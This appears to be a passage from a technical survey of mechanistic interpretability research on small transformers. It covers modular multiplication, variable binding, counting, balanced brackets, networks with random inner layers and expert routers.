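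### Proving how much an explanation covers

Wu and colleagues measured how complete an explanation is by using it to prove that a network is accurate. They first built an idealised copy of the network whose weights follow the explanation exactly. The copy's margin is the same for every pair, so they could find it with a single run. They then used the differences between the two sets of weights to calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the margin exceeds this limit for a pair, the real network must answer that pair correctly. The share of such pairs is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

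A false explanation cannot raise this minimum above the true accuracy, because the calculation lowers the minimum for every departure from the real weights. Swaroop's rebuilt networks lacked this safeguard.

As with Yip and colleagues' error limits, the proof is informative only if it takes less computation than trying all 14,400 pairs. The table shows the results for 100 networks trained on permutations of five cards.

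| Basis of the proof | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | |
| Combined description | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Combined description, only the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | |

The proven minimum averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for about half. In the 45 networks that did not fit the description, the direction d varied between neurons or some pairs of points were missing. These differences would have been easy to overlook without the attempted proofs, because all 100 networks matched both earlier descriptions.

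A minimum accuracy of zero does not show that an explanation is wrong, because Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything the coset account leaves open in order to turn it into a proof. This included the exact values that neurons assign to cosets, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high minimum is strong evidence only about accuracy, and the same method gave no useful limits on the loss. It also worked less well for the even permutations of five cards, where 78 per cent of the networks did not fit the description.

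### Multiplication that cannot be undone

Multiplication modulo a prime is closely related to the addition studied earlier. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and the powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which is 5. Nguyen calls a transformer's version of this method the discrete-log clock, because such exponents are called discrete logarithms. An earlier study that Nguyen cites found all frequencies in networks trained on multiplication, rather than a few. Waves over the exponents would produce this result, because they look irregular when the numbers are in their usual order.

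With a composite modulus, you can't always recover one factor from the product and the other factor. Modulo 15, for example, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12. The numbers therefore no longer form a group under multiplication, and the matrix method fails because it needs an inverse for every answer.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that networks solve modular multiplication by working in regions. Each region contains the numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a region. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 acts as 1 within the region. The inverse of 12 in this region is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. A network could first determine which region the product is in, then use these inverses to score the possible answers in that region.

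Chen and colleagues tested this mainly on a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165 = 3 × 5 × 11. The numbers fall into eight regions, one of which contains only 0. For each of the other seven, they reordered the numbers to match the region's group structure and looked for waves in the embedding. They then checked how well the local scoring rule, restricted to the strongest frequencies, fitted the network's scores. They did not select frequencies for the two smallest regions in the table.

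| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in the region | Frequencies selected | Share of embedding power | Variance of scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 33 | 4 | | | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | | | 99.4% |

The largest regions provide the best evidence for waves in the embedding, because an even spread of power would put only about 10 per cent of it in 8 of 79 frequencies, but 57 per cent in 4 of 7. The fit to the scores is weakest in those same regions. The 99.4 per cent fit for the smallest region means little, because with only two possible answers, any network that prefers the right one by a steady margin would fit well.

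The regions for 3 and 5 use the same frequencies for the part of their structure that comes from the factor 11, which suggests that the network reuses waves across regions instead of learning each region separately. The strongest frequencies changed across seeds, but the division into regions remained.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that attention directs each product to its region. One head's attention weights form blocks that follow the regions, while the other three heads show finer patterns within them. But a network without attention learned the task faster and performed equally well, so the task does not require attention. In the feedforward block, the neurons' activity shows the regions and periodic patterns inside them. This evidence is visual, and Chen and colleagues leave a full account of how the neurons multiply to later work.

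Wave-like structure therefore survives within the regions, at least in the embedding, but nobody has shown that the network uses it. Chen and colleagues call their evidence "only correlational" and plan to add ablations and activation patching. Their account also covers only moduli that are not divisible by any square larger than 1. Modulo 12, for example, 2 × 2 = 4 falls outside the region containing 2 and 10, and neither number can act as 1 within that region.

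## Attention that finds the operands

Constant attention is enough for plain modular addition, and Chen and colleagues' network learned modular multiplication faster without attention. In both tasks the two numbers always appear in the same positions, so the network never has to find them. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a task in which the network does have to find the numbers.

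The network is a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. It has one attention head per layer and a single feedforward block of 512 neurons after the second head. Each operand is either a number or one of 12 variables, whose values appear earlier in the input. Random padding shifts the positions of these values, so the network cannot rely on fixed positions to find them.

### One sum, step by step

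One of the inputs, with dots for padding, is:

> a 3 c 58 · d 19 f 6 b 47 · + b f =

The answer is 53, because b is 47 and f is 6. The values of a, c and d are irrelevant.

In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it. The position of 47 receives a transformed copy of b's embedding, which works as a tag, and the position of 6 receives the tag for f. The equals sign attends to the two positions just before it and receives both tags. In the second layer, attention scores are highest between positions with the same tag, so the equals sign attends to 47 and 6 and receives a transformed copy of each. The feedforward block turns these two copies into 53.

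| Stage | At the position of 47 | At the position of 6 | At the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attention layer | 47, tag b | 6, tag f | tags b and f |
| After the second attention layer | | | copies of 47 and 6 |
| After the feedforward block | | | 53 |

This attention mechanism is a variant of an induction head, a mechanism in language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Here the copied numbers go to the adder instead of straight to the output.

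Exoo and colleagues found the matching rule in the weights as well as in plots of attention. They calculated the second layer's score for every pair of variable tags, and each tag scored highest with itself. Among positions where a variable could stand, the first layer's weights also favour the one immediately before a number. This evidence covers all 12 variables, so it doesn't depend on a choice of example inputs. They report the same attention patterns in other training runs but analysed the mechanism in only one.

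### What reaches the adder

If this account is right, the feedforward block should receive the same input whether a number was written out or looked up. Exoo and colleagues compared these inputs across prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Prompts with the same underlying sum, such as 3 + 4 and b + 4 with b set to 3, gave very similar vectors, while prompts with different sums did not. The block's input also closely matched the sum of the transformed copies of the two operands.

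These results come from comparing activations, and Exoo and colleagues did not back them up with activation patching. They did run the adder on its own, giving it only the two transformed copies. It was right for all but two of the 3,481 pairs of numbers (99.94 per cent), so it needs nothing else from the prompt.

Linear probes could not predict the network's answer from the vector before the feedforward block but could do so after it. Exoo and colleagues take this as evidence that the block does the adding. But the probes' failure before the block follows from what they had already found. If the vector is a sum of one part for each operand, a linear probe's score for any answer is a term that depends only on a plus a term that depends only on b. Averaged over all pairs, the score for the correct answer then equals the score for the answer one above it, so no linear probe could get every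 pair right.

Inside the block, the input to a neuron is one wave in the first number plus one wave in the second, the same form that McCracken and colleagues found in other transformers. Exoo and colleagues illustrate this with only one neuron, of frequency 11, so the evidence is weaker than for the networks in earlier sections. Because both numbers pass through the same weights on their way to the block, the two waves must have the same phase. Under Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' theorem, a frequency group forms a disc in this case.

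### Addition first, then variables

The network learned to add written-out numbers in the first 5,000 steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables jumped later, between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Over the same 100 steps, the equals sign began to attend to variables as well as numbers in the first layer, and the tags began to match in the second layer.

Exoo and colleagues' theory of this order starts with a simplified network that can already add. They prove that one step of training on sums with a single variable pushes the second layer's attention towards matching tags. Attending to the right number improves the answer only if the adder can use it, so the training signal for the search depends on a working adder. The proof assumes that the first layer's tags are already in place and that there are far more positions than variables, but the real network had 16 positions and 12 variables.

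Exoo and colleagues held back two kinds of examples, one that tests the adder and one that tests the search for operands. For the first, they removed about 30 per cent of the number pairs from training in every form, written out or with variables, and the network got 99.4 per cent of these right. For the second, they barred certain variables from one side of the plus sign, and the network got 99.6 per cent of the unseen orders right.

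The second kind of generalisation came late, between steps 14,500 and 16,000. Until then, the equals sign attended too weakly to b when b was the second operand, and the network failed on those sums. (Exoo and colleagues say in one place that b was excluded from the first position and in another that it was excluded from the second, so it is unclear which order was missing from training.) The same delay affected the variable k in another run.

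### Changing the value that attention carries

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses patching, which *Assign and Add* does not, on a related task without addition. Its 12-layer transformer reads 17-line programs with lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and must give the value of one variable. The answer can be up to four assignments away, and other assignments are distractors.

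Wu, Geiger and Millière ran each program again with a different number at the start of the chain and copied activations from that run into the original. In two- and three-step programs where the answer did not appear near the top, a few attention heads carried the new value along the right-hand sides of the relevant assignments. One head carried it across the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses the same operation. They also found a small set of directions that held the number and another that held the variable's name. Swapping only those directions changed the answer as predicted in 92 per cent of cases for numbers and 87 per cent for names.

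The trained network does not always follow the chain, though. Early in training, it learned to guess the number on the first or second line, which was right surprisingly often because long chains tend to start near the top. It kept the first-line shortcut alongside the general method. When the answer was on the first line, its value usually moved straight to the final position after the first layer. Patching also did not trace the value all the way along four-step chains, although the network answers these correctly too. The evidence that attention follows the chain is therefore strong for some programs and incomplete for others.

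### Position and content

A network that follows variables copies a value it has found. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, examined a small transformer that must also work out where each value belongs. An encoder with two layers reads the prompt and a decoder with two layers writes the answer. A prompt might contain:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A S B |
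| Colours of the symbols | A is red, B is blue, D is pink |
| Worked example | B S D gives pink, blue, pink |

In the worked example, the function S gives the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again. Applied to A and B, it gives blue, red, blue. The functions and colours change from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer them each time. It got 94 per cent of new prompts right.

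Tang and colleagues describe three stages:

1. In the worked example, each colour attends to its own symbol and picks up that symbol's position. The first pink gets "third" from D.
2. Each colour also picks up the position of its symbol in the question. Blue gets "third" from B, and red gets "first" from A.
3. To write the first colour of the answer, the decoder attends to the first colour in the worked example and picks up "third". It then attends to the colour marked "third" in the question, which is blue, and copies it.

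Where the network attends depends only on position, and it copies whatever colour is there, so it can apply S to symbols that never appeared with S before. It also needs no separate representation of S, and linear probes trained to identify the function did no better than chance.

Tang and colleagues tested this description by steering the output. They swapped the position information of A and B on its way to the colours and left the decoder's side of the match unchanged. If the network matches positions, attention should move to the other colour, and it did. Shuffling positions at random did not produce the same shift. This is better evidence than an ablation, because many kinds of damage can make a network fail, but few would make it choose one particular wrong colour.

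Accuracy fell only from 94 to 76 per cent, although a complete exchange should have made most answers involving two different symbols wrong. Tang and colleagues explain that other heads do similar work, and removing any single head made little difference. They deliberately reduced the circuit to the smallest set of heads that could account for the behaviour, so their description omits some of the routes the network uses.

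Nearly the same set of heads appeared in a second network with more layers and fewer heads per layer. The method is also quite rigid. Moving the function symbol from the middle to the front, as in S A B, reduced accuracy to chance. The first stage explains why, since the network seems to work out a symbol's place by comparing its position with the function symbol's.

### Counting with and without comparison

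Attention can look just as meaningful when another part of the network makes the comparison. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, showed this with networks that report how often each letter in a sequence occurs. For A B D D B B, the answer is 1 3 2 2 3 3. Their main networks had one attention layer and one feedforward block, and counted letters in ten-letter sequences drawn from a 32-letter alphabet.

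In relation-based counting, attention compares each letter with all the others. Every match adds the same amount along one shared direction, so the total grows with the count, and a single hidden neuron can extract it. In inventory-based counting, attention may mix all the letters in equal proportions. The feedforward block then needs at least one neuron per letter of the alphabet. The neuron for B is active only at positions that hold a B, and its activity grows with the share of B in the mix.

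Which method a network can use depends on whether the attention weights at each position must sum to one, as they do in standard attention. If they must, a direction that all letters share has the same total whether B occurs once or five times, so it can't carry the count. Behrens and colleagues found that networks with standard attention still learned to give matching letters more weight than other letters. But these networks came close to perfect accuracy only with about as many neurons as letters, because the feedforward block had to keep the inventory. Someone who looked only at the attention map would probably conclude, wrongly, that attention does the counting.

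Adding a start symbol to the sequence solves the problem. The network doesn't need to count that symbol, so the share of attention it receives can vary with the number of matches. A trained network of this kind reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with only two hidden neurons.

To support the two methods, Behrens and colleagues built weights by hand that solve the task exactly, and they fed artificial mixtures of letters into trained feedforward blocks. When a network is large enough for either method, they could not tell which one it learns or whether it combines them.

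### When there is nothing to choose

Researchers can find out which attention heads matter in ordinary modular arithmetic without learning what those heads select. In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They copied one head's output at the final position from one sum into another and measured how far the scores moved towards the second sum's answer. After 1,000 steps, when the network had memorised its training examples, the influential heads were scattered across all the layers. After 100,000 steps, when it had generalised, they were concentrated in the early and late layers. Bypassing the heads in any middle layer then made almost no difference, but bypassing those in early or late layers made accuracy collapse.

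This supports the claim that the finished network depends on fewer of its layers, which is not very surprising because one layer is enough for modular addition. It is also unclear which layers are idle. The main text gives layers 16 to 31, but an appendix gives about 4 to 44. Other appendices report that the middle layers simplify most during training and that the layers that simplify most also matter most, which is hard to reconcile with the middle layers being idle.

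A high score also doesn't show that a head selects anything. A head that always gave both numbers the same fixed weight would carry information about them, and copying its output would still change the answer. When the operands are in fixed positions, patching a head's output can't distinguish such a head from one that searches for them. In *Assign and Add*, a head with fixed weights would also bring in the values of a, c and d, so the task requires selection.

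These cases suggest that attention is easiest to interpret when the relevant positions change between inputs or between steps of the answer. In multi-digit addition, for example, each digit of the answer depends on different digits of the input. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a transformer that adds numbers of up to four digits and writes the last digit of the answer first. At each step, it attends mostly to the relevant input digits and less to the digits before them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) derives a tree of attended positions for each digit of a product.

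When every position always matters, as in modular addition or counting, a transformer does not need a readable attention pattern, because the feedforward block can compute the answer from a fixed mixture of the positions. But a task that requires the model to select certain positions does not guarantee a readable pattern, as the next section shows for transformers that match brackets.

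## Balanced brackets and networks with random inner layers

Matching brackets, like looking up variables, seems to require a network to pick out particular positions. In `[ ( ) ( )`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `]`, because only the square bracket is still open. A programmer would solve this with a stack, putting each opening bracket on top of a pile and taking the top one off whenever a closing bracket arrives. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket may come next. Mathematicians call the sets of properly balanced strings Dyck languages. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open.

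A transformer could imitate the stack by always attending to the last bracket still open. Earlier researchers had built such transformers by hand and had seen the pattern in some trained ones. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that very different attention patterns can solve the task equally well, and most of the networks they trained did not show the stack-like pattern.

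### Cancelling matched pairs

The proof concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, each bracket x contributes its value V(x), multiplied by a weight that depends on the attention score s(x, y) between x and the latest bracket y. Once a closing bracket c has matched an opening bracket o, neither affects what may come next, so their contributions should cancel:

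$$e^{s(o,y)}\,V(o)+e^{s(c,y)}\,V(c)=0$$

Because the values don't depend on y, the equation can hold for every y only if the gap between the two scores, s(o, y) − s(c, y), is constant. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition and prove that perfect predictions on strings of any length require it, provided every bracket contributes something. If a pair left even a small remainder, inserting that pair thousands of times would make the total remainder outweigh the information about which bracket was still open.

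They also prove that the condition is sufficient, given suitable encodings and a large enough feedforward block. Many different attention patterns satisfy it. A head could give each opening bracket three times the weight of its closing bracket, as long as the closing bracket's value vector is three times as large and points the opposite way. It could also attend equally to every position. The table shows how uniform attention handles `[ ( ) [ ]`. The network keeps a separate direction for each combination of bracket type and depth, adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for the bracket that closes it.

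| Direction | `[` | `(` | `)` | `[` | `]` | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, depth 1 | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| Round, depth 2 | | 1 | −1 | | | 0 |
| Square, depth 2 | | | | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Only the first square bracket is left, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. When several brackets are open, the feedforward block reads the direction for the current depth. The block in the proof has six layers, more than usual, but Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99 per cent accuracy.

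A uniform attention map reveals nothing about brackets, even though the method behind it is easy to describe. The theorem therefore shows that attention patterns need not be interpretable, which is a weaker claim than that transformers are uninterpretable. Wen and colleagues criticize "myopic" methods, which examine one component at a time, and write that this criticism doesn't contradict work on whole mechanisms, such as Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition.

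An attention pattern that looks meaningful can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy strings of brackets, and it did so with over 90 per cent accuracy. Its attention seemed to focus on closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The network could copy without attention because residual connections carry the content of each position past the attention layer.

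### Reading a single weight matrix

Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about weights. They start with a large transformer whose weights are all random and prune it, setting some weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. If the large transformer is wide enough and has four times as many layers as a given smaller transformer, there is almost certainly a way to prune it so that it behaves nearly the same as the smaller one.

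In the proof, half of the large network's layers compute the smaller network's function, and the other half pass their input on unchanged. The pass-through layers can be at any depth. Therefore, for any single weight matrix, there are two ways to prune the large network that give the same pruned matrix but make the whole network compute different functions.

Ordinary training doesn't produce networks this way, so the theorem provides little evidence about how often examining a single matrix leads to wrong conclusions in practice. It also doesn't affect analyses that trace how several matrices work together.

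### How much trained networks differ

To see which solutions training produces, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the networks predicted at least 97 per cent of closing brackets correctly. To compare two networks, the researchers summed the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. Over 40 random starts, this sum averaged 2.20 for a string of 16 brackets when the networks had information about positions and 2.27 when they did not. Pairs of random attention patterns averaged 2.85.

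The networks clearly did not all learn the same pattern, but being close to the random baseline does not mean their patterns were very different. Random patterns spread their weight over many positions, so they differ little from one another. Two patterns that each put all their weight on a single position, but never the same one, would score about 30.

A slightly different design provides stronger evidence. On strings of 19 brackets, the networks' second layers differed by 7.0 to 9.3 on average, and the third layers of deeper networks differed by 24 to 26. The random baseline was 3.33, and scores this far above it are possible only if the networks concentrate their attention on different positions.

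However, the average fell to 0.24 when the first layer passed on only type and depth, as in the theorem. With a given encoding of type and depth, training therefore produced a much narrower range of patterns than the theorem allows. The patterns still changed with the encoding and the learning rate, and most were not stack-like.

The networks also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not learned a fully general method. Wen and colleagues tried to encourage one by adding a term to the training loss. It penalised the network if putting a block of nested, matched brackets in front of a string changed the network's scores for that string. In networks with the restricted first layer, this brought attention closer to balance and improved accuracy on long strings. The term favours attention that lets matched pairs cancel, not stack-like attention in particular. On strings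 that could end with brackets still open, more balanced attention was no longer associated with better accuracy on long strings, although the added term still helped.

### Whether training favours readable solutions

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern only which solutions exist. Training may be unlikely to find some of these solutions, and may favour ones that people can interpret. Later work on brackets provides some support for this view.

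In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer, but on sequences with 20 to 40 bracket types and maximum depths of 10 to 18. In their main networks, the second layer gave at least 98 per cent of its attention to the last open bracket, which would get about 1.3 per cent if attention were uniform. This is almost exactly the stack-like pattern that Wen and colleagues rarely found.

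To test whether the networks use this attention, Sharma and colleagues also blocked attention to the last open bracket in the harder versions of the task. Accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking attention to a random position lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but this is a weak control because a random position receives almost no attention. Activation patching gave further evidence, since restoring the correct activations at the closing bracket did not help before the second layer's attention. The information about the open bracket must therefore arrive there during that step.

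The mechanism was the same in most of the other runs, but in one the first layer did the matching instead. So even when training favours a readable pattern, a researcher can't assume it will appear in the same layer each time.

The two groups' results may differ because cancelling pairs requires more dimensions when there are more types of bracket. The construction in the proof uses one direction for each type at each depth. That makes 8 directions in Wen and colleagues' task, where the networks had 50 dimensions, but 200 in Sharma and colleagues' easiest task, where the networks had at most 64. Looking up the last open bracket doesn't require so many directions. Neither group tested this explanation, and their training data also differed in other ways, such as the length of the strings.

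*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) treats readability as a property of the whole network. The method rewrites a transformer as a program, then removes every step that makes little difference to the output. For one network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the initial program had more than 16 million lines, and pruning reduced it to three.

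For strings with one type of bracket and a maximum depth of 4, Huang and colleagues recovered a program that uses uniform attention to count opening and closing brackets. The feedforward block then allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are open. At maximum depths of 2 and 12, the networks gave opening and closing brackets different weights, which made the programs more complicated. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a counting recipe similar to the depth-4 program and notes that trained transformers learn it.

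Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it matched the network's output on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They found successful programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network generalised to longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets). They found none for networks that failed to generalise. This fits with Wen and colleagues' networks, which did poorly on long strings and mostly had unreadable attention. But Huang and colleagues looked for the network that generalised best on each task, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a readable network.

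Attention can also be readable in more complicated bracket tasks. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a transformer that turns one balanced sequence into another. The transformer first attends to positions at the greatest depth, and in many examples its attention then moves rightward through positions of decreasing depth.

### Training only the embeddings

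Wen and colleagues' pruning argument requires choosing which random weights to keep. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left all the attention and feedforward weights in both inner layers at their random starting values, without pruning any. They trained only the token and position embeddings and the output layer, which turns the final activations into scores. The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts. Width is the number of activations at each position.

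| Task | Random inner layers, width 1,024 | Random inner layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Judging whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

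Wide networks with random inner layers solved all four tasks. For modular addition, Zhong and Andreas had to train both the embeddings and the output layer. Training only the output layer gave 0.4 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, and training only the embeddings gave 1.2 per cent.

The inner weights contain no information about the task, because they were random and never changed. The learned structure is in the embeddings and the output layer, and in how they fit the random weights. In modular addition, the number embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas calculated the two measures from *The Clock and the Pizza* and concluded that the network's method resembles Clock, but the evidence is mixed. Its distance irrelevance of 0.88 is close to that of the earlier Clock network, but its gradient symmetricity, also 0.88, is much closer to the Pizza network's.

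The activations also have structure, but it is spread across many of them. In the modular addition network, ten well-chosen directions accounted for 64 per cent of the variance after the first layer, while the ten most variable single activations accounted for only 3.3 per cent. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection, meaning that training finds embeddings that keep the activations within a few directions where the random layers already compute something useful.

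A neuron with untrained random weights will still have a periodic input if it receives periodic embeddings, so periodic activity alone is poor evidence that training gave a neuron its role. This is one reason to run feature-finding tools on random networks too, as a later section discusses. The untrained neuron should usually mix all the frequencies in the embeddings, whereas most neurons in fully trained networks end up with one.

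Random inner layers are much less useful when a task needs many directions. In Zhong and Andreas's test of memorising random associations, networks with random inner layers learned 4.5 per cent of the associations, while fully trained networks of the same size learned 80.5 per cent. On simple stories, a network with random inner layers and width 512 predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one with width 32. Networks with random inner layers therefore succeed at modular addition partly because the task needs few directions.

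### Freezing attention

Embeddings can produce readable attention patterns even when the query and key weights are random. Zhong and Andreas found that when the task was to find a marker's value, each value attended to its marker in the first layer, and the final marker attended to the matching value in the second. Attention still depended on the input, so suitable embeddings could direct it to the right tokens.

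Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, distinguished attention with random weights from attention that cannot respond to the input. One design freezes the query and key weights at random values but trains everything else. Another replaces attention with a fixed random mixture of positions, the same for every input. The table compares both with a standard transformer. In the repeated lookup task, the network finds a symbol's previous occurrence, moves to the symbol that followed it, and repeats the process from there.

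| Task | Standard | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Finding the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated lookup | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |

The fixed mixture works for both kinds of addition, where the relevant digits or numbers are always in the same positions. It also works for brackets. Dong and colleagues used only one type of bracket, so their networks could count brackets instead of finding the one that is still open. Their result is therefore compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that blocking one attention link ruins accuracy. The fixed mixture fails when the network must look up a position that changes with the input.

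Freezing only the queries and keys had little effect on any of these tasks. Dong and colleagues also found an induction head in one of these networks, similar to the mechanism that looks up variables in *Assign and Add*. An attention head can therefore have a clear role even if its query and key weights stay random throughout training. Someone could see this role by watching the head find the right value in an input, but not by examining those weights alone. The next section covers routers with frozen random weights, which raise the same problem for the experts they select.

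## Expert routers and multiplicative gates

In many language models, a router sends each token to one or a few experts, which are small feedforward blocks that replace a single large one. Experts would be natural units to interpret if each had a speciality, as the name suggests. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, studied experts on tasks small enough to check this. Splitting the block into experts changed what the rest of the network learned, even when the router's weights stayed random throughout training.

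They trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads on addition modulo 113, the letter-counting task that Behrens and colleagues used, and a carry task. In the carry task, the network adds 7 to a number from 0 to 999. It reads and writes the digits in reverse order, so for 593 + 7 = 600 it reads 3, 9, 5 and writes 0, 0, 6, 0. The fourth output digit is needed only for answers of 1,000 or more. The ones digit always needs 7 added, while each later digit needs either a carried 1 or no change.

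### How a router chooses

At each position, the feedforward block receives a list of activations, x. An ordinary, or dense, block computes:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

The matrix W_up forms the neurons' inputs, σ is the activation function, and W_down turns the neurons' activity into the block's output. In the carry task, the dense block has 256 neurons. The version with experts divides them into four blocks of 64 and adds a router, a matrix W_r with one row for each expert:

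$$p(x)=\text{softmax}(W_r\,x)$$

With top-1 routing, the expert with the highest score processes the position and the other three do nothing. An extra term in the training loss discourages the router from sending almost every position to one expert. The network has about as many weights as before, but each position can use only a quarter of the neurons.

### Removing the feedforward block

To measure attention's contribution, Smithline and Mascioli set the feedforward block's output to zero in the trained networks and counted the digits that were still correct. The table shows the results for the carry task, with the standard deviation over five seeds where they report one.

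| Feedforward block | Neurons available to each position | Accuracy without the block |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 of 256 | 11.9% ± 3.6 |
| Narrow | 64 of 64 | 23.7% ± 5.3 |
| Four experts, learned router, one chosen | 64 of 256 | 44.3% ± 12.5 |
| Four experts, frozen random router, one chosen | 64 of 256 | 49.1% ± 9.5 |
| Four experts, learned router, two chosen | 128 of 256 | 18.7% |

The narrow block tests the effect of having fewer neurons at each position, which accounts for 12 points of accuracy. Using four experts with 64 neurons each keeps that number the same but sends different inputs through different neurons, and accuracy rises by another 21 points. This step also quadruples the number of weights, so the gain may not come entirely from the division into experts. The effect remains when the router is frozen and can't learn. Choosing two experts instead of one doubles the neurons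 at each position and removes most of the effect. Accuracy falls below that of the narrow block even though the experts still divide up the inputs, so the two causes don't simply add together.

Attention can take over some of this work because adding 7 to a single digit only requires looking up one of ten answers. Smithline and Mascioli also trained networks whose feedforward block stayed at its random starting weights, and these still learned the carry task perfectly. Attention can take over much less of the work in modular addition. Without the feedforward block, networks with experts got 7.5 per cent of sums right and dense networks got 1.3 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for guessing. In the counting task, accuracy fell to about 10 to 12 per cent for every design.

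The narrow block's score of 23.7 per cent on the carry task is below two simple baselines. A network that wrote 0 for every digit would score 32 per cent, because the last digit is 0 for 993 of the 1,000 numbers. Copying the input digits and writing 0 at the end would score 56 per cent. The narrow block's lead over the dense block may therefore reflect only which digits a damaged network outputs by default.

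The evidence for the networks with experts is better. Their accuracy was between 38 and 56 per cent at every digit position, compared with about 10 per cent for the dense networks. Copying always gets the ones digit wrong, so attention must have been doing some of the adding. Smithline and Mascioli also measured how much each part of the intact networks contributed to the correct answer's score. Attention contributed about 60 per cent in networks with experts and about 40 per cent in dense ones.

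### What five seeds can show

The frozen router's average is 4.8 points higher than the learned router's, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.56). With only five networks of each kind and so much variation among them, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 points lower for the frozen router to about 23 points higher. Learned routing could therefore raise the average by as much as switching from the dense block to the narrow one does, and this experiment might not detect it.

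The frozen-router networks scored far above the dense ones, so a large shift towards attention can happen without a learned router. This doesn't show that frozen and learned routing have equal effects, and Smithline and Mascioli mostly say, cautiously, that learned routing makes "no detectable" additional contribution. A second comparison, with gated experts, gave 36.0 per cent for frozen routers and 32.5 per cent for learned ones, which makes a large benefit from learning somewhat less likely.

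### Random weights do not mean random choices

A frozen router still responds to its input. It multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix, so the same activations always go to the same expert, and similar activations get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, 2026) prove a limit on how far two tokens' router scores can differ, given the distance between their activations. Two tokens with similar scores can still have dissimilar activations, because a router can ignore a difference between them.

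Training can also change the activations that reach the router. If two inputs need the same processing, training can adjust the embeddings and attention so that the frozen matrix sends both to the same expert. The networks with random inner layers in the previous section worked similarly, since their trained embeddings made use of random weights.

Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, compared frozen routers with truly arbitrary choices. They trained 12-layer language models with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. In one version, the router used new random scores on every pass through the network. The table gives accuracy at choosing the right ending for a text (HellaSwag) and perplexity (lower is better) on the last words of passages (LAMBADA).

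| Feedforward block | HellaSwag accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 33.3% | 31.6 |
| Experts, learned router | 38.5% | 19.3 |
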